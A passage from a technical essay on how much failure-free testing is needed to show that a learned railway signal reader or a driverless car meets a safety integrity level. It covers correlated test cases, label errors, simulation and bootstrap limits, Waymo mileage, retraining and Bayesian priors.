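So a learned system can meet Schäbe and Braband's demand, provided that someone quantifies "similar" and includes that number in the target. It also helps to deliberately vary things that should make no difference, such as the individual camera or the time of year, as the assessors who used the GPS jammer did.

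### Images that are nearly copies

A camera taking ten images a second produces a million images in 28 hours, but most are nearly the same as the one before. If the model reads one image of a scene correctly, it will probably read the next one correctly too, so the second adds little information.

Effective sample size is the number of independent cases that would give the same precision as the correlated cases in the sample. For n cases in groups of m, it is

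n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where ρ is the correlation between the results of any two cases in the same group. At ρ = 0, one result gives no information about another. At ρ = 1, all cases in a group succeed or fail together.

The formula comes from the variance of a sum. If each result has variance σ², the sum of m independent results has variance mσ². A correlation of ρ between results adds ρσ² for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs, which multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The testers must multiply the number of cases by this factor to get the same precision.

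If 1,000,000 images come in groups of 50 with a correlation of 0.9 within each group, the divisor is 1 + 49 × 0.9 = 45.1, so the images are worth about 22,000 independent ones. There are 20,000 groups, so the 49 extra images in each group together add only about a tenth of an independent case. If the test found no errors, testers who counted every image would claim a 95% limit of 3 × 10⁻⁶, when the evidence supports about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴.

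In a zero-failure test the formula is only a guide, since it concerns the precision of an average. It also requires a value for ρ, and testers cannot measure the correlation between dangerous errors if none have occurred. They could measure it for harmless errors and hope that dangerous ones are correlated to the same degree. Counting groups instead of images is safer. If the model fails on a share p of images, the chance that it fails on at least one image in a group is at least p, whatever the correlation. Thus 20,000 independent groups without a failure justify a limit of 3/20,000, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁴.

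The signal reader's test counts a whole approach to a signal as one case. But approaches can be correlated too, when they share a signal, a foggy morning or a dirty lens, and even a weak correlation greatly reduces the effective sample size when the groups are large. Suppose the 600,000 approaches for SIL 1 consist of 3,000 passes by each of 200 signals, with a correlation of only 0.01 between passes of the same signal. By the formula, they are equivalent to about 19,000 independent approaches.

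The testers have to accept this reduction if they want their claim to cover other lines, because the 200 signals are then a small sample from a larger population. They don't have to accept it if the train will only ever pass those 200 signals, in the same proportions as in the test. The test has then covered every signal, and the signals' peculiarities are part of the rate being measured.

An assessor who is unsure whether the tests are independent can also include that uncertainty in the calculation. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows how to do this with Bayesian methods and derives conservative limits for tests that reveal no failures.

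### Errors in the ground truth

To recognise a failure, testers need the ground truth, which is the correct answer for each case. Ladkin and Littlewood require failure detection to be perfect, with no missed failures and no false alarms. Human labellers fall far short of this standard. An error rate of one in 1,000 is good, since popular public image collections have often had a few per cent of their labels wrong.

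Suppose the target is 10⁻⁶ and the testers have a million signals labelled red, of which 1,000 were really green. A perfect reader would call those 1,000 green, and each would look like a dangerous error. A reader exactly at the target would add about one real dangerous error. Both would have a measured error rate of about 10⁻³, a thousand times the target, because of the wrong labels. To measure a lower rate, someone has to check every disagreement between reader and label against better evidence. That takes about a thousand checks, which is manageable, and they would find the real error.

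Checking only the cases where the reader and the labeller disagree misses any red signal that both mistake for green. If their mistakes were independent, this would not matter, because it would happen to only one red signal in a billion (10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶). But the low sun that misled the labeller may also mislead the reader. If the reader shares just one in 100 of the labeller's mistakes, it misreads at least one red signal in 100,000, which is ten times the target, and the test could still show no failures. The risk is probably greatest when another neural network proposes the labels, especially one trained on similar data.

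The testers could audit a random selection of the agreements, but showing that fewer than one in a million hides a failure would take about three million audits. It is better to get the ground truth from a source whose errors have different causes from the reader's. The interlocking controls the signals, so its command log can show what each signal should have displayed, regardless of visibility. The log can also be wrong, for instance if its clock is a few seconds out, but its errors should rarely coincide with the reader's.

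Testers can also remove failures by accident when they clean their data. Ladkin and Littlewood warn that one failure may mask another. If the camera briefly freezes, testers will tend to discard the recording as faulty, although the frozen image may be what made the reader report green. Ladkin and Littlewood allow testers to leave out such cases only if the other component's failures are statistically independent of those of the component under test. If the testers can reconstruct the input the reader received, they can keep the case and score it.

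### Adding the remaining doubts to the failure rate

Some wrong labels will survive every check, and some operators will use the system where nobody tested it. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, object that safety arguments usually discuss such problems only in words, if at all. They add them to the failure rate:

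failure rate in use ≤ (t + w)(1 − s) + s.

Here t is the upper limit from the test, w is the probability that a label is wrong, and s is the probability that the system is operating outside its intended scope. Adding w assumes the worst case, that every wrong label hides a dangerous error. Adding s likewise assumes that the system fails every time it is out of scope, because no test can represent the endless variety of inputs there.

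Kläs and colleagues give the example of a component that recognises stop signs on public roads in Germany and may miss at most 0.2% of them without giving a warning. The developers test it on 100,000 images of stop signs and want 99.99% confidence. Kläs and colleagues assume a probability of 0.0005 that the component is used out of scope, for example because a driver crosses into France or the authorities redesign the sign. They assume a probability of 0.001 for wrong labels.

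| Included besides the test result | Limit left for the test | Misses allowed in 100,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0020 | fewer than 149 |
| Use out of scope | 0.0015 | about 105 |
| Wrong labels | 0.0010 | fewer than 64 |
| Both | 0.0005 | about 25 |

The developers can recover some of this with checks during operation. In the example, a monitor catches 85 of about 200 misses, which justifies a claim that it catches at least 30%. A GPS check turns the component off abroad, where half of the out-of-scope use occurs. Together, the two checks raise the limit left for the test from 0.0005 to 0.0015. Kläs and colleagues advise against claiming a number for more sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar inputs, because nobody has a representative sample of everything outside the scope.

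They arrange all this as an assurance case, a structured argument in which evidence supports smaller claims, which together support the main claim that the component meets its target. The smaller claims cover how the engineers derived the target, the failure rate in the test, the probability of staying in scope and the effectiveness of the checks during operation. These depend on claims that the data are representative and correctly labelled, and that the developers did not use them in training. An assessor can then see which figures come from measurement and which from judgement.

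The two additions, the rate of wrong labels and the probability of use out of scope, are among the weaker figures. The rate of wrong labels in the example is an assumption. Kläs and colleagues suggest estimating it from how often several labellers agree, but this misses mistakes that all of them make. The probability of use out of scope is based partly on data about where vehicles have been and partly on expert opinion, and it grows with time.

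Rough estimates are good enough for a target of 0.2%, but the signal reader's SIL 1 limit is 5 × 10⁻⁶. Under the same assumptions, wrong labels would exceed that limit 200 times over and use out of scope 100 times over, before the test had begun. A signalling log could reduce the figure for wrong labels, and a position check could keep the reader switched off on lines where nobody has tested it. Unfamiliar weather or a new type of signal is harder to exclude. To show from experience that fewer than one red signal in a million is out of scope, the operator would need records of about three million red signals, five times as many as the SIL 1 test requires.

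## Collecting enough cases, and what a change to the model does to the count

The time needed to collect that many red signals depends on the size of the fleet. A fleet of 500 trains, each running 4,000 hours a year and meeting one red signal an hour, would meet 2 million red signals a year. The table shows how long this fleet would need to complete the zero-failure test at 95% confidence, and how many trains would be needed to complete it in five years. The last column assumes that a person needs 30 seconds to look at one approach and write down the correct answer.

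| Level | Red signals for the reader | Time with 500 trains | Trains for a five-year test | Labelling by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 600,000 | 4 months | 30 | 3 person-years |
| SIL 2 | 6 million | 3 years | 300 | 30 person-years |
| SIL 3 | 60 million | 30 years | 3,000 | 300 person-years |
| SIL 4 | 600 million | 300 years | 30,000 | 3,000 person-years |

The fleet could finish the SIL 1 test in four months, but a test from May to August would include no snow. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* notes that a proven-in-use argument under IEC 61508 needs a record of a year or longer. In a full year the fleet meets far more red signals than the zero-failure test requires. The surplus lets the testers plan a test that tolerates four misread signals. A good reader is less likely to fail that test by bad luck.

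A test for SIL 3 would take about as long as the working life of a train. The cameras, the computers and many of the signals would change several times during that time.

Labelling by hand is already expensive at SIL 2, and labels this accurate need more than 30 seconds of one person's time each. Using the interlocking's command log takes much less work, because a computer can compare it with the reader's answers and people only have to check the disagreements. If the two disagree about one red signal in 10,000, there are 60 cases to check at SIL 1 and 60,000 at SIL 4. At a quarter of an hour each, the 60,000 would take about nine person-years. Few learned systems have such a log, though. For a system that detects people on the track, for example, there is no record of everyone who was there.

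Storage costs money too. At half a megabyte per image, the 200 images of one approach take up 100 megabytes, and a year's approaches take up 200 terabytes. The testers could delete each recording once they have compared the answers, but then they couldn't replay it when the developers produce a new version.

### Where the cases can come from

In shadow operation, the signal reader runs on live images while a human drives the train and nothing acts on the reader's answers. Braband and Schäbe call this letting the system run along in an idle mode. It is the best source of cases for the signal reader because situations come up as often as they do in real service, and the reader's mistakes harm nobody.

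Shadow operation works less well for a system whose outputs affect what it sees next. A learned steering system, for example, always sees the road from where the human driver has put the car. It never has to recover from its own small steering errors, so the test would miss failures that build up over several seconds.

Existing fleets may already have years of video from cameras fitted for another purpose. Such recordings cost little, but the camera, its position and its settings have to match the reader's, because the model's error rate may differ on other images. The testers also need to know how the operator chose what to keep. An archive of near misses has the wrong mix of situations, and so does one with all the dark and blurry footage deleted.

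#### Simulated cases

A simulator can produce any number of cases whose correct answers are known in advance. But the testers have to show that the reader misreads a simulated signal at least as often as the real signal it stands for. They can, for example, re-create recorded approaches in the simulator and compare the reader's answers on the two versions.

If they do this for 3,000 approaches and never find one that the reader gets wrong in reality and right in the simulator, the 95% upper limit on the frequency of such cases is one in 1,000. That is 200 times the reader's whole SIL 1 limit. Reducing it to the SIL 1 limit would take 600,000 real approaches, which would be enough to test the reader directly. Comparing the reader's confidence scores on each pair reveals more than comparing its final answers, but someone still has to justify applying the results from ordinary scenes to the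 rare ones that cause failures. So a claim that rests on simulation needs a reason from physics or optics to trust the simulated images, as well as a comparison with real ones.

#### Resampled and recombined cases

Braband and Schäbe also consider the bootstrap, a statistical method that draws new random samples from an existing one. They warn that using only the original data reproduces the original sample and adds little knowledge. It adds none to a zero-failure test, because a frozen network usually gives the same answer to the same image. If it read 600,000 signals correctly, it will also read every copy of them correctly.

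Suppose the testers draw 6 million signals from those 600,000 and claim SIL 2. A reader exactly at the SIL 2 limit would have only a 5% chance of passing a test on 6 million independent signals. It would have a 74% chance of passing the test on the redrawn signals, because it would pass whenever it passed the original 600,000.

Testers can fit a statistical model to the data and simulate new cases from it, but these are only as good as the model. Another suggestion is to cut up recordings and recombine the parts, so that pieces of several sensor sequences describe an object nobody has recorded. Testers could put 200 signals in front of 3,000 recorded backgrounds and get 600,000 combinations. This might expose a failure that needs a particular signal against a particular background. But if the reader fails when a low sun shines on a wet lens, and none of the 3,000 backgrounds includes that,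 none of the 600,000 combinations will either. Some combinations would also be impossible, such as snow in a tunnel, and the rest would not occur in their natural proportions. Recombined data are therefore useful for finding failures, but they can't support a claim about how rare those failures are.

That leaves shadow operation as the main source for the proof. It also explains how Braband and Schäbe can call the statistical approach feasible with automatic data collection and still think that tests and operating experience suffice only for low levels such as SIL 1. With automatic collection, a fleet of 500 trains can gather enough cases for SIL 1 in a year and for SIL 2 in three. Doing the same for SIL 3 would take a fleet ten times as large. Their judgement is therefore about right for railways, if slightly pessimistic about SIL 2, but whether it holds depends on how many units an operator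 has and how strict the hourly limit is for each case.

### A target within reach and one out of reach

Testing can support a target that looks strict when demands are rare and testers can simulate them. Salako and Zhao mention a target of 10⁻⁴ per demand for the protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station. They explain in a footnote that this target applied to a hardwired secondary system and that the software-based primary system had a target of 10⁻³. Multiplying the two targets, which assumes that the systems fail independently, gives the 10⁻⁷ that Littlewood and Strigini report for the protection as a whole.

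Bishop and Povyakalo report 5,000 simulated demands for the software. If none of them failed, that is enough to show a failure probability of 10⁻³ per demand at 99% confidence, which takes 4,600. Showing 10⁻⁴ would take 46,000. If each simulated demand took five minutes, one test rig would need 17 days for the 5,000 and 160 days for the 46,000. A real reactor would need many thousands of years to produce as many demands.

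More demands help only if they differ from one another. Salako and Zhao describe a test sequence with two numbers, the probability x of failing on a demand and the probability λ of failing on the next demand after a failure. If the tests are independent, λ equals x. If λ is 1, every test has the same result as the first, and the system passes any number of them with probability 1 − x. A system that fails on one demand in 10,000 would then have a 99.99% chance of passing 46 million tests, the same as its chance of passing one.

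They apply this to an assessor who thinks there is a 5% chance that the results are positively correlated. On the most pessimistic reading of that doubt, the assessor's confidence that the system meets the target rises at first as failure-free tests accumulate, then falls towards zero. Even a good system should fail eventually if the tests are independent, so an enormous number of passes makes it more plausible that the tests were all alike, or that the testers could not recognise a failure.

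The eventual fall depends on the assessor giving no weight to the possibility that the software has no faults. Salako and Zhao say that allowing for this possibility seems to bring the result much closer to that of the ordinary calculation. The possibility is negligible for a large neural network, so the warning applies fully to learned systems.

The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine could never have built up a long enough record to demonstrate its safety integrity. Schäbe and Braband put the number of treatments before the first overdose at 50,000, half of an estimated total of 100,000. The 11 machines together worked 20 machine-years of 250 days each, so with an eight-hour working day, those 50,000 treatments took about 20,000 hours. The 95% upper limit on the rate of dangerous failures is then 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, 15 times the SIL 1 limit. The 11 machines would have needed almost 14 years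 without an overdose to demonstrate SIL 1, and more than 1,300 years to demonstrate SIL 3.

On the day before the first overdose, the limit per treatment was 3/50,000, or 6 × 10⁻⁵. Six overdoses in about 100,000 treatments is the same rate. Anyone who had done this calculation in 1985 would have had fair warning, even though the record contained no failures at that point.

### Driverless cars

In 2016, researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. The American rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the zero-failure formula the cars would need to travel 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a death.

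Waymo's taxis, which operate in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) puts the total at 170 million in December 2025, so the fleet added about 17 million miles a month over those months. At that pace it would have passed 350 million by the end of November 2026.

The distance is long enough, but there have been deaths. Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 Incident Tracker* dates the first fatal collision involving a fully driverless car to January 2025. Understanding AI describes another in September 2025, when a motorcycle hit a Waymo from behind as the car was leaving the road to park, and the impact threw the rider in front of another vehicle. According to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026), a man died in Dallas in August 2026 after a car knocked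 him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. The Dallas crash happened after the 271.3 million miles were driven.

A fair comparison has to include deaths that the Waymo did not cause, because the human rate of 1.09 includes everyone who died on the roads, whoever was to blame. If both deaths from 2025 count, the required distance rises to 6.3/p, or about 580 million miles. The 95% upper limit from the miles driven so far is 2.3 deaths per 100 million miles, about twice the human rate. This is not evidence that Waymos are worse than human drivers, who at the national rate would have had about three deaths over the same distance, but there are too few deaths to tell which is safer.

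The human rate needs adjusting. Waymo explains that a fleet's record includes every crash involving one of its cars, while the crash rate per mile for all traffic counts a two-car collision only once. Correcting for this would raise the human rate and shorten the required distance. The national figure also includes rural roads and freeways, where few of the 271.3 million miles were driven.

#### The SIL that the miles could support

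At an average of 25 miles an hour, 271.3 million miles take about 10.9 million hours. Even if the cars had made no dangerous error in that time, the 95% upper limit would be 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is in the SIL 2 band. At 15 miles an hour, which may be more realistic in city traffic, the limit would be 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, still in the SIL 2 band. At 25 miles an hour, demonstrating SIL 3 would take 750 million miles without a dangerous error, and SIL 4 would take 7.5 billion. At the Waymo fleet's reported pace of over 4 million miles a week, 7.5 billion miles would take up to 36 years.

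The cars did make dangerous errors, however. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that California restricted Waymo's freeway driving in May 2026 after incidents in construction zones. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure near Burlingame. Waymo says the recent incidents caused no injuries or collisions. But driving into a closed work zone can lead to harm, so it counts as a dangerous failure for a SIL even when no harm results.

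#### Injuries as a separate question

Waymo's best-known safety figures concern injuries, which are much more common than deaths. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. That is about 180 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,020, a difference too large to be explained by chance. For crashes that kill or seriously injure someone, the figures imply about three where human drivers would have had 58. The 95% upper limit on that count of three is 7.8, which would still be an 87% reduction.

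Independent research supports the direction of these results. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a research institute that American insurers fund, reports 68% fewer crashes per mile in four cities, counting only crashes that people would typically report to the police.

This is good evidence that the cars make city streets safer, but it does not give an upper limit on dangerous failures, because the number of crashes is a poor measure of them. Understanding AI reviewed 78 Waymo crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind in 48 of them, and a moving Waymo hit someone and plausibly shared the blame in only one. Most of the 78 would not count as dangerous failures of the driving system, while the cars in the construction zone would count even though they hit nothing.

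### What interrupts the count

The calculations for Waymo treat 271.3 million miles as the record of a single system. Those miles are the combined record of many systems under Schäbe and Braband's rule that a bug fix usually turns a component into a different one. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, which makes it hard to draw definite conclusions from past miles. Waymo announced in July 2026 that it is also moving its sixth-generation system to a new vehicle, a Hyundai.

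If a version of the software stayed in service for six weeks, the fleet would drive about 24 million miles with it, or just under a million hours at 25 miles an hour. With no dangerous failures, this would support SIL 1. The railway operator has the same problem on a smaller scale. If the developers update the signal reader every two months, each version meets only about 330,000 red signals, too few to complete the SIL 1 test.

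The rule is stricter than engineers need for some conventional software, where they can trace which functions a change affects and retest only those. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* says that nobody can trace the effects of retraining in enough detail to do this, so the whole system needs validating again each time. It adds that a proven-in-use argument requires the identical binary file, which rules out retraining altogether, and acknowledges that this would stop learned components from improving quickly. An operator who retrains a model to improve it therefore has to start its record again.

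Waymo's record shows why an assessor should be careful about assuming that a repaired version is at least as safe as the one before. California's regulator found that Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones after the corrective changes that followed the incidents in May. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* describes a similar case. Waymo changed its software in November 2025 to stop its cars from driving past stopped school buses. A year later the American road safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the change had worked, noting that most of the reported incidents came after it. The fleet had grown, so more driving could explain part of that, but a fully successful repair would have left no later incidents.

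#### A new environment

The software that brought down Ariane 5 was reused unchanged from Ariane 4, so only its environment was new. To save computing time, the engineers had protected only four of seven variables against values that were too large. They left the other three, including the one for horizontal movement, unprotected because they believed that the values were physically limited or had a wide margin. This was true on Ariane 4's flight path. Schäbe and Braband say that the engineers also reduced testing for the new rocket because of the software's record on Ariane 4.

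That record was weak evidence even without the change. If the software worked in all 116 missions, as Schäbe and Braband assume, the 95% upper limit on its failure probability was 2.6% per mission. The 116 missions include flights up to 2003, seven years after the Ariane 5 accident, so the engineers had fewer to rely on.

Driverless cars face this problem whenever they enter a new city. In July 2026, Waymo was preparing to launch in Denver, which gets a lot of snow. Waymo acknowledges that the cities in its data get no appreciable snow, so its mileage so far cannot support a claim about safety in a Denver winter.

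An environment can also drift without anyone deciding to change it. Trees grow in front of signals, railways replace filament lamps with LEDs and camera lenses age. Braband and Schäbe list an unchanging operating environment as a minimum requirement, which no railway can fully meet. The operator can, however, keep comparing the reader with the signalling log after it enters service. A reader with a tenth of the permitted error rate at SIL 1 would misread about one red signal a year across the fleet of 500 trains. If drift raised the error rate to the limit, the reader would misread about ten a year, and the operator would probably notice within a few months.

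### Carrying credit from one version to the next

The best way to preserve a test record after the model changes is to replay the recorded cases. If the testers have kept their 600,000 recorded approaches and the developers have never seen them, the testers can run a retrained reader on the same approaches. At 20 seconds per approach, 1,000 computers finish in under four hours. Replay is valid here because the reader's output doesn't affect the images, so the new version would have received exactly the same ones. The usual precautions against using a second sample repeatedly still apply, and the recordings gradually go out of date. For a driverless car, replay can test only perception. Once a new version brakes earlier than the old one, other drivers would have reacted differently, so the rest of the recording no longer shows what would have happened.

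When replay is impossible, an assessor may still want to give the new version some credit for its predecessor's record. Salako and Zhao point to Bayesian methods by Littlewood and colleagues for cases where there is evidence that a new system improves on the old one.

Suppose the old reader got through a full year, or 2 million red signals, without a dangerous error, and the assessor is therefore 95% sure that its error rate is below 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. Suppose the assessor is also 90% sure that retraining has not made it worse. The chance that at least one of these beliefs is wrong is at most 15%, so the assessor can be at least 85% sure that the new reader is below 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ too. The SIL 1 limit is 5 × 10⁻⁶. In the worst case, the new reader is exactly at 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ with probability 0.85 and just above the SIL 1 limit with probability 0.15. After m new cases without a failure, the probability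 that it meets the limit is

0.85 e^(−0.0000015m) / [0.85 e^(−0.0000015m) + 0.15 e^(−0.000005m)].

This reaches 95% at about 350,000 cases, instead of the 600,000 that a fresh test requires.

The saving exists because the old record was better than necessary. If the old reader had passed only the minimum test of 600,000, the worst case would put the 15% just above the SIL 1 limit and the 85% exactly at it. No feasible test could distinguish the two, so the credit would be worthless. The calculation also depends on the 90% figure, for which there may be little evidence. Littlewood and Strigini's objection that a repair can introduce an arbitrarily bad fault applies here too.

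Other methods adjust confidence while the system is in service. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, try this in a simulator with a network that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In its design-time test, the network found 2,334 cones and missed 106. The method divides confidence in a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With r successes and s failures, these are r/(r + s + 2), s/(r + s + 2) and 2/(r + s + 2) respectively.

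During operation, a monitor checks ten images at a time and records a failure for each image in which the network misses at least half of the nearby cones. Ten images without a failure give a belief of 0.83 and an uncertainty of 0.17, which the method merges with the existing confidence. If there are failures, the method also moves some of the belief directly to disbelief, so confidence drops at once and recovers slowly. Herd and Heinemann depart from Bayesian statistics here because they want confidence to react quickly to warning signs.

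The method assumes that successive groups of ten images are independent, which is doubtful for video. It also requires the true positions of the cones, which are available in the simulator but not on a real road. Its output is a degree of belief in a claim, so it cannot replace an upper limit on the failure rate. It is better suited to raising an alarm than to proving a SIL. Herd and Heinemann suggest that a drop in confidence could prompt engineers to retrain the model, but retraining would start a new count under the same-component rule.

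## Reducing the number of tests with other evidence and targeted sampling

When a fleet cannot collect enough cases, an engineer can try to manage with fewer. The four main ways are to count evidence from before the test, prove part of the inputs safe, divide the inputs into classes, or test mostly where failures are likely. Each replaces the missing cases with an assumption, so the safety claim is no more reliable than that assumption.

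### Evidence from before the test

The zero-failure test ignores everything the assessor knew about the system beforehand. Bayesian inference includes it. The assessor gives each possible failure rate x a starting weight f(x), called the prior, and multiplies it by the chance that a system with that rate would have passed. After n cases without a failure, the assessor's confidence that the rate is below the limit p is

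∫₀ᵖ (1 − x)ⁿ f(x) dx / ∫₀¹ (1 − x)ⁿ f(x) dx.

A flat prior gives every rate the same weight, as Littlewood and Strigini's observer did, and reduces the formula to 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ⁺¹. The classical calculation has n in the exponent, so the flat prior saves exactly one case. For a limit of 0.1, the test takes 28 cases instead of 29, and the signal reader still needs about 600,000 red signals for SIL 1.

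Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to very low rates and reduces the required number of cases from 3/p to about 1.9/p. This reduction of about a third comes entirely from the shape of the prior, without any additional evidence.

Prior knowledge rarely determines a full prior distribution. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) gives the example of an assessor who is 80% confident that a failure rate is below 10⁻³. Infinitely many priors fit that belief. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few such beliefs and, of the priors that fit them, uses the one that gives the least confidence in the system.

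Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the failure rate is at most ε, which is well below the limit p. As in the calculation for the retrained signal reader, the worst prior puts the whole 90% exactly at ε and the other 10% just above p, where a system misses the target but has the best chance of passing anyway. After n cases without a failure, the confidence is

0.9 e^(−εn) / [0.9 e^(−εn) + 0.1 e^(−pn)].

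This is 95% when (p − ε) × n equals ln(19/9), or 0.75.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies the method to RAND's question about driverless cars and gets 69 million miles, compared with RAND's 275 million. The lower figure depends on a strong prior belief, because the assessor must be 90% sure, before the cars drive those miles, that their death rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate.

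The saving depends heavily on how sure the assessor is. The table shows the effect for the signal reader at SIL 1.

| Belief beforehand that the error rate is at most a tenth of the limit | Red signals without failure for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50% | 654,000 |
| 80% | 346,000 |
| 90% | 166,000 |
| 94% | 43,000 |

An assessor who is 50% sure needs slightly more cases than the ordinary test requires, because the method assumes that the remaining 50% of the probability lies just above the limit. The method therefore helps mostly assessors who are nearly convinced. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) correctly states that the method could reduce the testing of driverless cars to a feasible level, provided that confidence is relatively high at the outset. For conventional software, assessors base such confidence partly on the development process. For a large network, the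 best sources are probably the record of a similar predecessor and a large set of tuning data, but Littlewood and Strigini's doubt about justifying strong starting beliefs applies to both.

If failures occur during the test, the conservative method can require more testing than other methods instead of less. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* also considers a fleet with 43 deaths, about the number expected over 5 billion miles at a death rate 20% below that of human drivers. With the same kind of prior belief, the conservative method then needs 10 to 20 times as many miles as the other methods. The worst prior places the assessor's belief on rates so close to zero that 43 deaths would be almost impossible, so the belief gives no support to the safety claim. This matters for learned systems because their developers usually expect some errors.

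#### Doubts about independence

The calculations so far assume that the tests are independent. The theorem that Salako and Zhao proved in 2022 lets an assessor include doubts about this. It uses their two probabilities, x of failing on a demand and λ of failing again straight after a failure. For x to stay the same throughout, the probability of failing after a success has to be (1 − λ)x/(1 − x). The system therefore passes n tests in a row with probability

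(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹.

When λ equals x, this is the familiar (1 − x)ⁿ.

The assessor states a full prior for x and two probabilities, φ₁ and φ₂. φ₁ is the probability that the results are negatively correlated, so failures tend to be followed by successes, and φ₂ is the probability that they are positively correlated. The theorem identifies the combination of x and λ that fits these beliefs and gives the least confidence. This combination assigns all of φ₂ to systems that miss the target and sets λ to 1 for them, so they almost always pass.

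One of the priors in the paper has an average failure probability of 10⁻⁴, equal to the target, and gives 63% confidence that the target is met before any testing. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, about 20,000 failure-free demands raise this confidence to 95%. If the assessor sees a 5% chance of positive correlation, confidence under the theorem's formula peaks at 83% after about 22,000 demands and falls to 65% by 100,000. It can reach 95% only if the assessor puts the chance of positive correlation below about 1%.

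The chance of negative correlation hardly changes the probability of passing at such low failure rates. The theorem covers only tests without failures, and Salako and Zhao mention machine learning as a reason to extend it.

Testers can reduce the doubt by resetting the system before each case and drawing the cases in random order. They can also run a deliberately damaged version of the model through the same test. If a version that should fail once in 1,000 cases completes 20,000 with no recorded failure, either the cases are too alike or the testers cannot recognise a failure.

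### Proving part of the inputs safe

If someone can prove that the system never fails on most of its inputs, testers only have to examine the rest. Let w be the share of operational inputs that the proof does not cover, and r the failure rate among them. The overall failure rate is then w × r, which is below p if r is below p/w. At 95% confidence, showing this takes

3 / (p/w) = 3w/p

failure-free cases from the unproved remainder. With p = 10⁻⁸ and w = 10⁻³, that is 300,000 cases instead of 300 million. If w is no larger than p, no tests are necessary, because the system meets the target even if it fails every time in the remainder.

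Ray and Thakkar derive this formula for ordinary programs. In their main example, a safety monitor receives a whole number that is usually small, and it can fail only when the number is 50 or more, which happens in 0.57% of cases. Their tool, DiSE, uses a solver (software that decides logical questions) to check whether any number below 50 could take a different path through the program. This one check settles 99.43% of the inputs, so the tool draws its samples only from 50 upwards, where each provides 176 times as much evidence about the fault as a sample drawn from ordinary use.

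This works because the tool can generate numbers above 50 directly. A railway cannot choose to encounter only red signals from the unproved remainder. With w = 10⁻³, only one red signal in a thousand would belong to it, so a fleet would still have to encounter 300 million red signals to find 300,000 from the remainder. The proof would reduce labelling and storage, but to reduce driving as well, the testers would need a simulator or a test track that can produce the remaining cases in their natural proportions.

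The value used for the share w also has to be right. If the operator expects 0.1% of inputs in the remainder and the true share is 0.5%, the limit on the failure rate is five times too low. The share is fairly easy to check, because a random sample of a few thousand inputs shows roughly how many fall outside the proof. Ray and Thakkar assume that the distribution of inputs is known exactly and leave uncertainty about it to future work.

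#### Proofs for perception networks

Even ordinary programs are often too complicated for this approach. Ray and Thakkar started from a public collection of 601 programs and could evaluate 126. Of those they left out, 158 used features that the tool does not support, such as floating-point numbers, and 147 exceeded the time limit. DiSE found the exact failure rate for 59 of the 126. The evaluation included no neural networks.

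Proofs about perception networks are usually much narrower. A typical proof shows that no disturbance up to a given size, such as a small change in brightness, alters the network's answer for one image. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) reports the results of many attempts at such proofs on a network that classifies objects on runways. For the larger disturbances, more than 1,000 attempts ended with a counterexample, meaning a disturbance that changed the network's answer.

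Success on every query would still not make w small. Each proof covers only images very close to one recorded image, and almost every image a camera takes in service lies outside all of these regions. A robustness proof also shows only that the network's answer stays the same, so if the answer is wrong for the recorded image, it is wrong for the nearby images too.

To prove that a network reads every red signal correctly, engineers would have to define mathematically which arrangements of pixels show a red signal. If they could write that definition, they would have little need for a learned system. Proof is more feasible for small networks that receive a few physical measurements, such as speed and distance, because an engineer can state the right answer for whole ranges of values. For camera images, partial proof does not currently seem able to shorten the test.

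### Dividing images into classes

A proof is unnecessary if testers can find groups of inputs that the network treats alike and then test each group. A team at the University of Bremen has worked out this approach for unstaffed freight trains that must detect obstacles on the track with cameras. The dangerous error is to report a clear track when there is an obstacle.

Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, begin with a plain random test. They expect a network to miss about 4% of obstacles and want to know this rate to within 0.1 percentage points, with 99.9% confidence. For n images the margin is

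1/(2n) + 3.09 × √(0.04 × 0.96 / n),

which falls to 0.001 at 367,702 images. An error rate of 4% is far from any SIL. The team relies on several redundant channels to make up the difference.

They distrust the plain test because a network may not distinguish images as people do. A tester might pick a car, a cow and a fallen tree as three different obstacles, but all three might exercise the same part of the network. This is a good objection to a sample picked by hand, but it does not apply to images drawn at random from operation, because their results are independent whatever happens inside the network.

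The alternative builds on the network's internal calculations and goes roughly as follows:

1. Put two images in the same class if one can be changed into the other along a chain of straight lines, without the network's answer changing on the way.
2. Use the labelled training and validation images to find as many classes as possible, and note for each whether the network's answer is correct, a missed obstacle or a false alarm.
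3. Draw new images at random, in batches large enough for each to include every known class.
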